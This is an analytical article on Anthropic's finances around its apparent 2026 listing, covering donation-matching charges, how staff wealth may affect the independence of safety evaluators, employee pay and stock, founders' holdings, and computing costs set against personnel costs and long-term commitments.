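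Employees can't spend what Anthropic adds to their donations, unlike a retirement match, which eventually belongs to them. An engineer who gives $830,000 in shares is $830,000 poorer before tax, however much Anthropic adds. Half of the staff receive nothing through the programme, so a company-wide average of $233,000 doesn't describe either them or the employees who take part.

The matching charge also poses a timing problem, because Anthropic records it when employees donate, whereas it records salaries and most stock awards over the period in which employees earn them. Somebody hired in 2022 can earn stock for four years and donate it in a single week. The entire match then falls in one quarter, including the part that relates to work done years earlier.

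Anthropic cut the match for new employees from three-for-one to one-for-one and lowered the cap from half to a quarter, then grew from 940 people to 5,300 in 21 months. This suggests that the match was not essential for recruiting most of them, though the rising value of Anthropic's stock may have made up for the worse terms.

On balance, the match is better reported next to the monthly figure than included in it. It is a real cost of Anthropic's promises to its staff, but adding one quarter's charge to one quarter's pay makes the cost of employing people appear to have doubled over the summer, when it probably fell. Multiplying the resulting $233,000 by twelve would also be misleading, because it would treat one quarter's charge as if it recurred all year.

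### Why did the charge jump?

The charges were much smaller before the third quarter. Weinberg reported in October that the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors included a non-cash charitable expense. Reported charitable contributions were $540 million for 2025 and about $125 million for the first quarter of 2026. These totals may include gifts other than matches.

Anthropic left between $1.16 billion and $1.28 billion of costs out of its adjusted profit in the second quarter. Stock pay probably accounted for at least $0.98 billion of this, so the charge for charity was probably no more than about $300 million.

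| Period | Charitable charges | Compared with personnel expense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (average quarter) | $135 million | – |
| January–March 2026 | about $125 million | about 9% |
| April–June 2026 | at most about $300 million (calculated) | at most about 19% |
| July–September 2026 | $2.0 billion (matching only) | about 117% |

The charge therefore grew about 16-fold between the first quarter and the third. Part of the reason must be the share price, because a company records a gift of stock at its value at the time. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, a 2.5-fold increase. Even if Anthropic valued the summer's gifts at the later IPO price, the increase since February would be only about fourfold. On these valuations, Anthropic must have matched at least four times as many shares in the third quarter as in the first.

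The approaching IPO probably explains most of that. Canelakes reports that most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing. According to AsiaOne, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anyone who wanted to donate sooner had a reason to do it before the listing. The workforce had also grown, and many people hired in 2025 would have earned their first shares by the summer if their awards had the common one-year wait.

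If the lock-up did bring donations forward, the charge should be small in the first months after the listing and could rise sharply once the lock-up ends. TechCrunch's estimate includes $53 billion of matches, more than 26 times the third-quarter charge. Anthropic may already have recorded some of these matches in earlier years, when its shares were worth far less, but further charges in the billions are likely if employees donate what they pledged.

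The $2.0 billion charge does not include the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned company to which Anthropic contributed 846.8 million of its shares. Anthropic announced the fund only in October, and Canelakes values the stake at about $74 billion in late November, far more than the charge. The contribution isn't a staff cost, because it doesn't depend on what employees give.

### Can charities funded by Anthropic's staff judge Anthropic?

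Some of the likely recipients assess whether AI companies are handling risks responsibly. Critics worry that these groups will come to depend on Anthropic's share price or on the goodwill of its employees. The match makes the problem larger because, on the three-for-one terms, Anthropic itself provides three-quarters of each gift.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the dangers of its models, recommends that major AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. The February 2026 version requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on that version, publicly acknowledged that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations"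 for possible reviewers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it has generally been stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Its stated rule would allow gifts from most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, who are neither executives nor people METR works with on those decisions. It is also unclear how the rule treats the company's share of a matched gift once a donor-advised fund has sold the stock and passed on the cash.

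Other groups have looser rules or no published ones. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from employees of the companies building the most capable models. Transformer also has an interest in the subject, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker that advises such donors.

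Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability. But he also said he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it well. Both points seem right, but they apply to different recipients. A laboratory studying how models work can take the money with little harm to its results, but that is harder for an auditor who judges whether Anthropic has kept its promises.

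A charity that holds Anthropic shares directly has a financial interest in the company, because it gains when the price rises. A charity that receives cash from a donor-advised fund holds no shares through that gift, although its future grants may still depend on the price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at least two charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei their votes through irrevocable proxies. Those agreements show that some charities hold Anthropic stock directly, but not that the shares came from employee gifts.

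Even if no organisation changes its findings, donors who own Anthropic stock may prefer to fund groups whose work is compatible with the company's growth. Transformer considers PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, unlikely to receive much of the money. A conflict-of-interest policy can't correct for this, because it covers only the gifts an organisation is offered.

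### Contractors, payroll tax, recruiting and acquisitions

The amendment's donation figure settles the question for matching. For other staff-related costs the published accounts of the filing settle much less.

The figure probably leaves out contractor fees. Like other AI developers, Anthropic uses contractors, including data workers who write and grade sample answers for training models, often through outside suppliers. Companies usually record the suppliers' bills as purchased services, and IT之家 does not list contractor fees among the components of personnel expense. If Anthropic did include them, the $107,000 would be too high, because the total was divided by 5,300 people, all of them employees.

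The same list includes payroll tax in the line, but part of that tax is recorded later than the related stock expense. A US employer owes payroll tax on a restricted stock unit when the employee receives the share, and records the tax then. For highly paid staff, this is mostly the 1.45% Medicare tax, which applies to all wages without a cap. An engineer who receives 100,000 shares at $83 would cost Anthropic about $120,000 in Medicare tax on top of the stock expense. For every $10 billion of stock delivered around the listing, the company would owe about $145 million, none of which would appear in the July–September figure.

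The figure probably includes only some recruiting costs. The salaries of Anthropic's own recruiters belong in personnel expense, but fees to outside search firms may be recorded elsewhere. Even high fees would barely change the average. If Anthropic had paid an agency $100,000 for each of 600 new employees in the quarter, the total of $60 million would add less than $4,000 per employee per month.

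Acquisitions could matter more, because technology companies sometimes buy a small firm mainly to hire its team. Suppose Anthropic paid $100 million in stock for a ten-person company, and $40 million of that depended on the founders staying for three years. Accounting rules treat the $40 million as pay, so it would add about $3.3 million a quarter to personnel expense. The other $60 million would count as the price of the business and be left out of personnel expense, even if Anthropic only wanted the team. All ten people would still be included in the headcount, so the average per employee would understate what Anthropic spent to hire them.

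## What do Anthropic's employees receive?

The $107,000 per employee per month is an average accounting cost, and most of it is stock valued on the day Anthropic granted it. Employees receive a much smaller monthly salary, plus stock that may become worth many times its recorded cost. Until July 2026, Dario Amodei's salary as chief executive was about $58,000 a month, a little over half the figure reported in headlines as the average employee's monthly pay.

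### Salaries

In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). "Staff" is a rank, usually one step above senior engineer, so the range applies to experienced people. The prospectus, which Reuters saw before it became public, also gives salaries for a few executives. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them.

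| Role | Annual salary | Per month (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff software engineer, advertised | $320,000–405,000 | $26,700–33,800 |
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer, 2025 | $720,250 | $60,000 |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, each, before July 2026 | $700,000 | $58,300 |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, each, since July 2026 | $1.4 million | $116,700 |

Only the Amodeis' new salaries exceed $107,000 a month.

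Personnel expense other than stock came to about $450,000 per employee a year, which is more than the top of the advertised salary range for an experienced engineer. Employer payroll taxes on a $360,000 salary are about $17,000, and good health insurance might add $25,000, for a total of about $400,000. Bonuses, sales commissions and higher salaries for some researchers probably make up the rest. About 90 of the more than 500 jobs Anthropic was advertising in August were in sales.

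Two common sources for salaries at technology companies leave out stock: job adverts and the wages that US employers disclose when they sponsor foreign workers for H-1B visas. Their figures are better compared with the $37,700 a month that isn't stock than with the full $107,000.

### What a stock grant became

Suppose an engineer joined in September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and received restricted stock units worth $2 million that vest over four years. By May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion, more than five times as high. Some of that increase was money that investors paid for new shares, so the price of each share rose less, to about 4.5 times its September level.

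The May price was $58.90 a share, adjusted for the 10-for-1 split that followed in September (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). That implies a September 2025 price of about $13, so the engineer's grant was for roughly 154,000 shares.

| Date | Share price | Value of the whole grant | Monthly expense Anthropic records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | about $13 | $2.0 million | $41,700 |
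| May 2026 | $58.90 | $9.1 million | $41,700 |
| IPO price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $12.8 million | $41,700 |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $15.0 million | $41,700 |
| Second day's close, 20 November | $88.30 | $13.6 million | $41,700 |

About 3,200 of these shares vest each month. At the IPO price they are worth $266,000, more than six times what Anthropic records for them. The gap would be wider if Anthropic's accountants valued its ordinary shares below the price investors paid in 2025.

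By the listing, the engineer had received only part of the $12.8 million. Fourteen of the 48 months had passed, so about 45,000 shares had vested, worth $3.7 million at $83 each. The tax authorities treat vested stock as income at its value on the day the employee receives it, and someone in California's top tax bracket would owe about half of that value in tax.

The value of a grant depends heavily on when it was made. A colleague who received the same $2 million grant in May 2026 would have about 34,000 shares, worth $2.8 million at the IPO price. Anthropic would record the same cost for both engineers, but the first engineer's grant would be worth $10 million more.

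Longer-serving employees hold stock options, which magnify the effect of a rising share price. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains the difference when the share is worth more. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the gain on the options alone is about $144 billion.

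Anthropic's recorded cost for those options was probably no more than about $5 billion. Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the value of a share on the day they grant it, and an option can't be worth more than the share it buys. Each of the 1.8 billion options was therefore worth at most about $2.91 when granted, unless the accountants later decided that the shares had been worth more.

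Public companies have to report both figures for their top executives. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, received $10.9 million in 2025 on the usual measure, Stanciuc reports. He received $213.9 million on the SEC's other measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock.

### How unevenly the stock is spread

Anthropic's employees held stock worth an estimated $232 billion at the IPO price, or about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The options and other awards in Cameron's account add up to about the same total after subtracting the price of exercising the options. If the estimate was made this way, it includes stock that employees haven't earned yet and leaves out shares they already own outright.

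The figures of $44 million and $107,000 a month are both poor guides to the typical employee. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. About 5,100 people, or 96% of the staff, held more than $1 million, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026).

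These counts give a rough median. If 2,800 of 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, the median employee holds just over that amount, less than a quarter of the average. The other 2,500 hold at most about $23 billion in total, around 10% of the wealth. These are model-based estimates, and other outlets give more cautious counts of the wealthiest employees. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026), for example, reports at least 400 people above $100 million. By either count, a minority of the staff holds most of the wealth.

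Joining early explains most of this. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS. Investors valued the company at just $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Sacra. People who joined in the summer of 2026 received their stock at prices much closer to $83.

### Turning stock into cash

While Anthropic was private, employees could sell shares only when the company arranged it. Sacra reports that the February 2026 tender offer valued the company at about $350 billion. That was roughly $25 a share, calculated as in the engineer's example.

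If staff sold the full $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that the tender allowed, those shares would have been worth $17 billion to $20 billion at the IPO price nine months later. Nobody knew that price in February, and an employee whose savings were nearly all in one private company had good reasons to take some cash.

The listing let staff sell their stock on a public market, within limits. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for several months after an IPO. Anthropic instead let employees other than the co-founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company publishes its 2026 results.

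Current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could together sell as many as 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth about $26 billion, or about 15 times Anthropic's personnel expense for the third quarter. It isn't known how many people sold shares under this allowance. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the volume doesn't show who the sellers were.

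A 10% limit on selling vested shares would have let the engineer hired in September 2025 sell about 4,500 shares. At the first day's closing price, that would have raised about $436,000 before tax, from a grant worth $15 million on paper.

MarketWatch lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, totalling about 1.3 billion shares, followed by 1.7 billion after the annual results. The releases before the results probably apply mostly to outside investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes them as covering "other restricted shares", and 35% of the staff group's holdings, about 1.1 billion shares, would fit within the 1.7 billion released after the results. More than half of employees' stock would still be locked up after that.

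The share price may be very different by then. On the first day, Anthropic's shares rose as much as 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the next evening they were 6% above it. That one-day fall of $8.87 a share, across 2.9 billion outstanding options and other awards, reduced the average employee's holding by about $4.9 million, nearly four times the $1.28 million that the average employee costs Anthropic in a year.

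Employees who wait to sell their shares can lose out. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

### The chief executive and the other co-founders

Dario Amodei received $18 million for 2025, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options. According to Stanciuc, the board has promised them both further restricted stock units, some conditional on their staying at Anthropic and some on the listing. The cost of the awards that depend on the listing should begin to appear in the fourth quarter.

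These sums hardly matter next to what the founders already own. A change of one dollar in the share price moves Dario Amodei's holding by about $240 million, more than 13 times his pay for 2025. Lichtenberg takes the seven co-founders' holdings on 30 September from the filing:

| Co-founder | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | 244.2 | $20.3 billion |
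| Chris Olah | 242.9 | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 | $19.2 billion |

Each count includes about 2.8 million options and restricted stock units that had vested or would vest within 60 days, just over 1% of the holding. The values are slightly too high because the founders must pay to exercise the options. Dario Amodei's count leaves out another 4.6 million shares that he has moved to donor-advised funds but still votes. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, but the filing doesn't define him as one of the seven founders or disclose his stake.

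The seven founders together raised nearly $2 billion in the IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That matches the 23.6 million shares existing holders planned to sell, worth $1.96 billion at $83 each. If the founders were the only sellers, they sold about 1.4% of their combined stake.

All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the IPO price, the pledges total about $112 billion and would leave each of them with roughly $4 billion. Dario Amodei has argued that the wealthy have an obligation to help with the inequality AI may cause, and has warned of a concentration of wealth that "will break society".

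If the founders kept the pledge, they would give up a great deal of money but still control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company the founders own holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. Giving away ordinary shares doesn't change that percentage.

### Does the money affect judgement about safety?

Since its founding, Anthropic has presented itself as a company that would put safety ahead of commercial success. Its employees now stand to lose far more money if it does. For someone with the median holding of about $10 million, a safety decision that halved the share price would mean a loss of $5 million, nearly 14 years of a staff engineer's base salary.

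Amodei has reportedly also expressed concern about keeping employees who are committed to the mission when the financial rewards are so large. Interviewers have been asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to an Axios report that Fore relays. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy.

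The interview question is a weak test because anyone applying to Anthropic can guess which answer the interviewer hopes for, and Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. An answer given before a person owns any stock is also poor evidence of how they will act with $10 million at stake. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave investors a different message in its first filing by playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

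Employees also have votes, so their views matter beyond their own work. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of its board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people with most of their wealth in Anthropic stock can help overrule trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

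On the other hand, an engineer with several million dollars in the bank can more easily resign over a safety decision, or risk dismissal by objecting to it, than one with a mortgage and no savings. International Business Times expects some newly wealthy employees to leave for other ventures. It cites *Going Entrepreneurial?*, a 2017 Federal Reserve working paper by Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie, which found that going public made a company's employees more likely to leave for start-ups. This supports the claim that wealth makes leaving easier, but it doesn't show that people leave on principle or that those who stay speak more freely.

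A case at OpenAI is more directly about speaking out. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take vested stock from departing employees unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher worried about safety, refused to sign even though he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that large holdings don't keep everyone quiet, but OpenAI presumably made the threat because it expected it to work on most people.

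No published study measures whether Anthropic's employees judge safety questions differently as their holdings grow. The argument that wealth frees employees to object depends on money they can use, and most of Anthropic's staff don't have it yet. An early employee with vested shares can sell some, keep the rest and resign, but someone hired in 2026 would forfeit nearly all of their stock by leaving. Anthropic hired most of its staff after 2024, so for a large part of the company the pressure to stay quiet is probably stronger than the freedom to object, at least until more of the stock vests and the selling limits end.

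## How does spending on staff compare with spending on computing?

Anthropic spent almost six times as much on computing as on staff in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, and its personnel expense was about $1.71 billion. In the first half of the year, it spent less than three times as much on computing ($8.945 billion) as on staff ($3.152 billion).

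Most of Anthropic's spending on computing is rent. The company's definition, quoted by Haranas (2026) in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, covers mainly fees to cloud providers, but also data-centre space, leased equipment, electricity that Anthropic has committed to buy, and software for running the machines.

| Period | Computing | Personnel | Computing ÷ personnel | Computing per dollar of revenue |
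| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | $2.34 billion | $0.54 billion | 4.3 | $2.01 |
| January–March 2026 | $3.39 billion | about $1.38 billion | 2.5 | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $5.56 billion | about $1.77 billion | 3.1 | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.86 billion | about $1.71 billion | 5.8 | $0.58 |

Several of these values are calculations. The 2025 values were calculated backwards from the growth rates Anthropic reported. The second quarter's computing cost is based on the 48 cents per dollar of revenue given by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the first quarter's is the half-year total minus that cost. The staff costs for those two quarters are the estimates given earlier.

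Over the year to June 2026, computing costs multiplied by 3.8 and staff costs by 5.9, mostly because of stock, so the ratio of computing to staff costs fell from above four to below three. Computing costs then rose by $4.3 billion, or 78%, in a single quarter while staff costs barely changed. This pushed the ratio back up, so the low ratio of early 2026 may have been unusual.

### The $5 billion of short-term computing

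Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter computing expense, on capacity rented under short-term commitments. In the amendment, as Rijo quotes it, Anthropic says this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity on its multi-year contracts. Customers that need chips at short notice pay the market price, but cloud providers usually give a discount to those that sign for several years, because a long contract helps the provider finance the data centre.

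The other $4.86 billion was less than Anthropic's total computing bill for the second quarter. Spending on the longer contracts probably did not fall, because the company was adding capacity. If it did not, the second quarter already included at least $0.7 billion of short-term computing, so some of the $5.0 billion was not new.

Anthropic hasn't said how large the price difference is, but its effect is easy to work out for a given premium:

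| Premium over long-term prices | Extra cost in the quarter | Computing ÷ personnel at long-term prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | $0.6 billion | 5.4 |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 4.8 |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 4.3 |

If short-term capacity cost 13% more than long-term capacity, the premium would have accounted for the whole operating loss of $567 million. At 50%, the premium would have been about as much as Anthropic spent on its entire staff. Even if short-term capacity cost twice as much, the same computing at long-term prices would still have cost more than four times as much as staff, well above the second quarter's ratio. Most of the increase therefore came from using more computing, unless the premium was very large.

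Revenue grew 47%, more slowly than the computing bill. When the first version of the filing appeared in October, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic made more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. The figure was $2.08 in the second quarter, but Sacra puts it at $1.72 in the third.

Anthropic aims to lower its computing costs with a programme of dedicated infrastructure called Anthropic Direct. According to Nolan, the company expects the programme to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it comes online. If it does, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on staff could fall without Anthropic using less computing or hiring anyone.

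### Where the $17.5 billion went

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter. Staff costs were 10%. The quarter's other operating costs are harder to assign because coverage of the amendment gives only some of the line items.

| Category, July–September 2026 | Cost | Share of costs | Share of revenue |
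| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.863 billion | 56% | 58% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships (estimate) | about $3.3 billion | 19% | 19% |
| Non-cash charitable contributions | $1.96 billion | 11% | 12% |
| Personnel | about $1.71 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Everything else (estimate) | about $0.7 billion | 4% | 4% |
| Total | $17.523 billion | 100% | 103% |

The charitable figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), is a more exact version of the $2.0 billion for donation matching. Subtracting computing, staff and charity leaves about $4.0 billion.

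Most of that remainder probably went to channel partners, the companies that resell Claude or offer it on their own platforms. Haranas reports sales, marketing and partnership costs of $3.17 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $120 million a year earlier. Partner fees rose by $2.7 billion, so they make up nearly all of these costs. The costs were 19.5% of first-half revenue, and the same share of third-quarter revenue would be $3.3 billion.

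Figures for the first half are consistent with this estimate. Operating costs for those six months were $16.98 billion. Subtracting computing, staff, and sales and partnerships leaves $1.7 billion, of which charity accounted for roughly $0.1 billion to $0.4 billion. Everything else, such as offices, lawyers, insurance and bought-in services, must have averaged $0.65 billion to $0.8 billion a quarter. The $0.7 billion left in the table for the third quarter falls within that range.

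If the estimate is right, staff were the fourth-largest cost of the quarter, behind computing, payments to partners that sell Claude, and the donation match. The payments to partners were almost twice what Anthropic spent on all of its employees, including its own salespeople.

Part of the reason is an accounting choice. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces gross. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. Under net accounting, it would record $80 of revenue and no such cost, and its profit would be the same.

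Anthropic reports revenue before deducting partner fees, which makes spending on both computing and staff look smaller relative to revenue. If it deducted those fees at their first-half rate of about 17%, third-quarter revenue would be about $14.1 billion, with computing equal to 70% of it and staff 12%. The ratio between computing and staff spending wouldn't change, which is one advantage of comparing them directly.

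### Computing cost per employee

Dividing the computing bill in the same way as the staff bill gives a much larger number:

$9.863 billion ÷ 15,900 employee-months ≈ $620,000 per employee-month

The result is about $659,000 or $701,000 per employee per month, using the earlier estimates of average headcount. It is $7.4 million per employee per year using the closing headcount.

Anthropic's revenue in the quarter was about $1,066,000 per employee per month. On the same basis, it spent $620,000 on computing, $107,000 on staff, $123,000 on charitable contributions and about $251,000 on everything else, mostly partner fees. Spending exceeded revenue by about $36,000, which is the operating loss per employee per month.

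Much of the $620,000 goes to answering customers' requests, which would arrive whether or not Anthropic hired anyone that month, so the figure doesn't show how much computing an average employee uses. A new lawyer or recruiter adds almost nothing to the computing bill apart from their own use of Claude, but a new researcher can add a great deal. Testing ideas about how to train models requires experiments on rented chips, and a single large experiment can cost more than employing the person who designed it.

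### Why the ratio needs care

The comparison depends on which staff costs are counted. EconoTimes reports third-quarter stock-based compensation of $1.07 billion, so other personnel costs were about $0.64 billion.

| Staff costs counted | Amount | Computing as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personnel expense without stock | $0.64 billion | 15 |
| Personnel expense | $1.71 billion | 5.8 |
| Personnel expense and charitable contributions | $3.67 billion | 2.7 |

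The multiple of 15 comes closest to comparing cash with cash, because it excludes stock, which Anthropic can't use to pay for electricity. The multiple of 5.8 includes stock, so it is a better measure of what the company gives up to employ people and to run machines.

Both figures also include spending outside research. Computing covers chips used to serve customers as well as to train new models and run experiments, and personnel covers sales, support, legal and finance staff as well as researchers. A large increase in customer demand can therefore raise the ratio of computing to staff spending even if Anthropic's research doesn't change.

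It would be cleaner to compare research computing with research staff, but it is unclear whether the filing reports research computing separately. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half, up 135% from a year earlier, and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't be for computing alone, because it is more than the $8.945 billion total for computing.

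The $9.7 billion and the $2.4 billion for serving customers add up to $12.1 billion, which is also the sum of the computing and personnel lines. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes staff costs, though the match may be a coincidence. If the $2.4 billion was all computing, about $6.5 billion of first-half computing spending went on training, experiments and internal use, which is twice the cost of Anthropic's entire staff.

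Research staff account for only part of personnel expense, and the coverage doesn't say how much. If they accounted for half, research computing cost about four times as much as research staff in the first half of the year, compared with 2.8 times for computing and staff across the whole company. In the third quarter it would have cost more than eight times as much, assuming the staff share was the same and serving customers still cost about 15% of revenue. The 15% figure is doubtful for that quarter, because some of the expensive short-term capacity may have been used to serve customers.

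### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

Anthropic's personnel expense in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of $6.8 billion. At that rate, the company would need about 130 years to spend $895.4 billion on its employees, and the first year's payments are ten times as large as a year of personnel expense. Between October 2027 and December 2030, the payments would average about $9.7 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on computing in the whole third quarter. To keep the ratio of computing to staff spending at six to one, Anthropic would then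 have to spend about as much on staff each month as it now spends in a quarter.

Some contracts are much easier to leave than others, so the total isn't a simple debt. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms of the main cloud agreements in the October version of the filing. Rijo reports that the amendment raised the Google minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

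| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | as with Amazon, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
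| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totaling about $276 billion, "regardless of actual usage."

Anthropic's flexible computing agreements are with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than five times Anthropic's monthly personnel expense. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could withdraw the capacity and Anthropic would have to buy computing on the short-term market again.

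On top of the cloud contracts, Anthropic has five-year leases worth about $161 billion for Google's AI chips through the chip company Broadcom, according to Parekh. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the stated total. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a research firm, told clients that his estimate of Anthropic's value would drop from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. The $447.5 billion is well below that threshold. Adding all of the outside payments would bring it to about $600 billion or slightly more, though some of those payments will probably come after 2030.

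### Which cost can Anthropic cut?

Anthropic can change its staff costs much sooner than its computing costs. It can freeze hiring immediately. Most American employees work without a fixed term, and US law generally requires a large employer to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. When employees leave, Anthropic also stops recording an expense for their unvested stock. Its computing contract with Amazon, by comparison, has more than nine years left.

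But cutting staff would save little compared with what Anthropic owes for computing. Laying off a tenth of its employees would save about $680 million a year at the average cost, and only about $260 million of that is not stock. Dismissing everybody would save $6.8 billion a year, less than a tenth of the computing payments due by September 2027. The company would also lose the people who know how to build its models, and competitors could quickly hire them.

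In a downturn Anthropic would therefore depend on revenue or on its reserves, which stood at $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September. Sacra puts its already contracted sales at $13.8 billion, only about a fifth of the computing payments due in the following year. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering customers discounts in return for fixed minimum spending over several years, which would shift part of the risk onto them.

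Shareholders fund both costs. Anthropic gives shares directly to its employees, while for computing it sells shares to investors and pays suppliers with the cash. Some of those investors are also its suppliers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Amazon's agreement provides up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Giving shares to employees and selling them to investors both dilute existing shareholders, but only the first appears in the accounts as stock-based compensation.

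### Earlier estimates of the staff share

Before a leading AI company published its accounts, outsiders had to estimate what share of a model's cost went to staff. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and examined OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra in more detail.

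To estimate hardware costs, they took the price of the chips and servers and assigned each model a share based on how much of their useful life its development used. They calculated this for the final training run, scaled it up to include experiments, and added the cost of electricity. To estimate staff costs, they estimated how many people had worked on the model and for how long, using published contributor lists where available, and multiplied by typical pay, including stock.

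Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Excluding stock, the staff share was 19% to 33%. These estimates are quite uncertain because lists of contributors don't show how long each person worked on the project.

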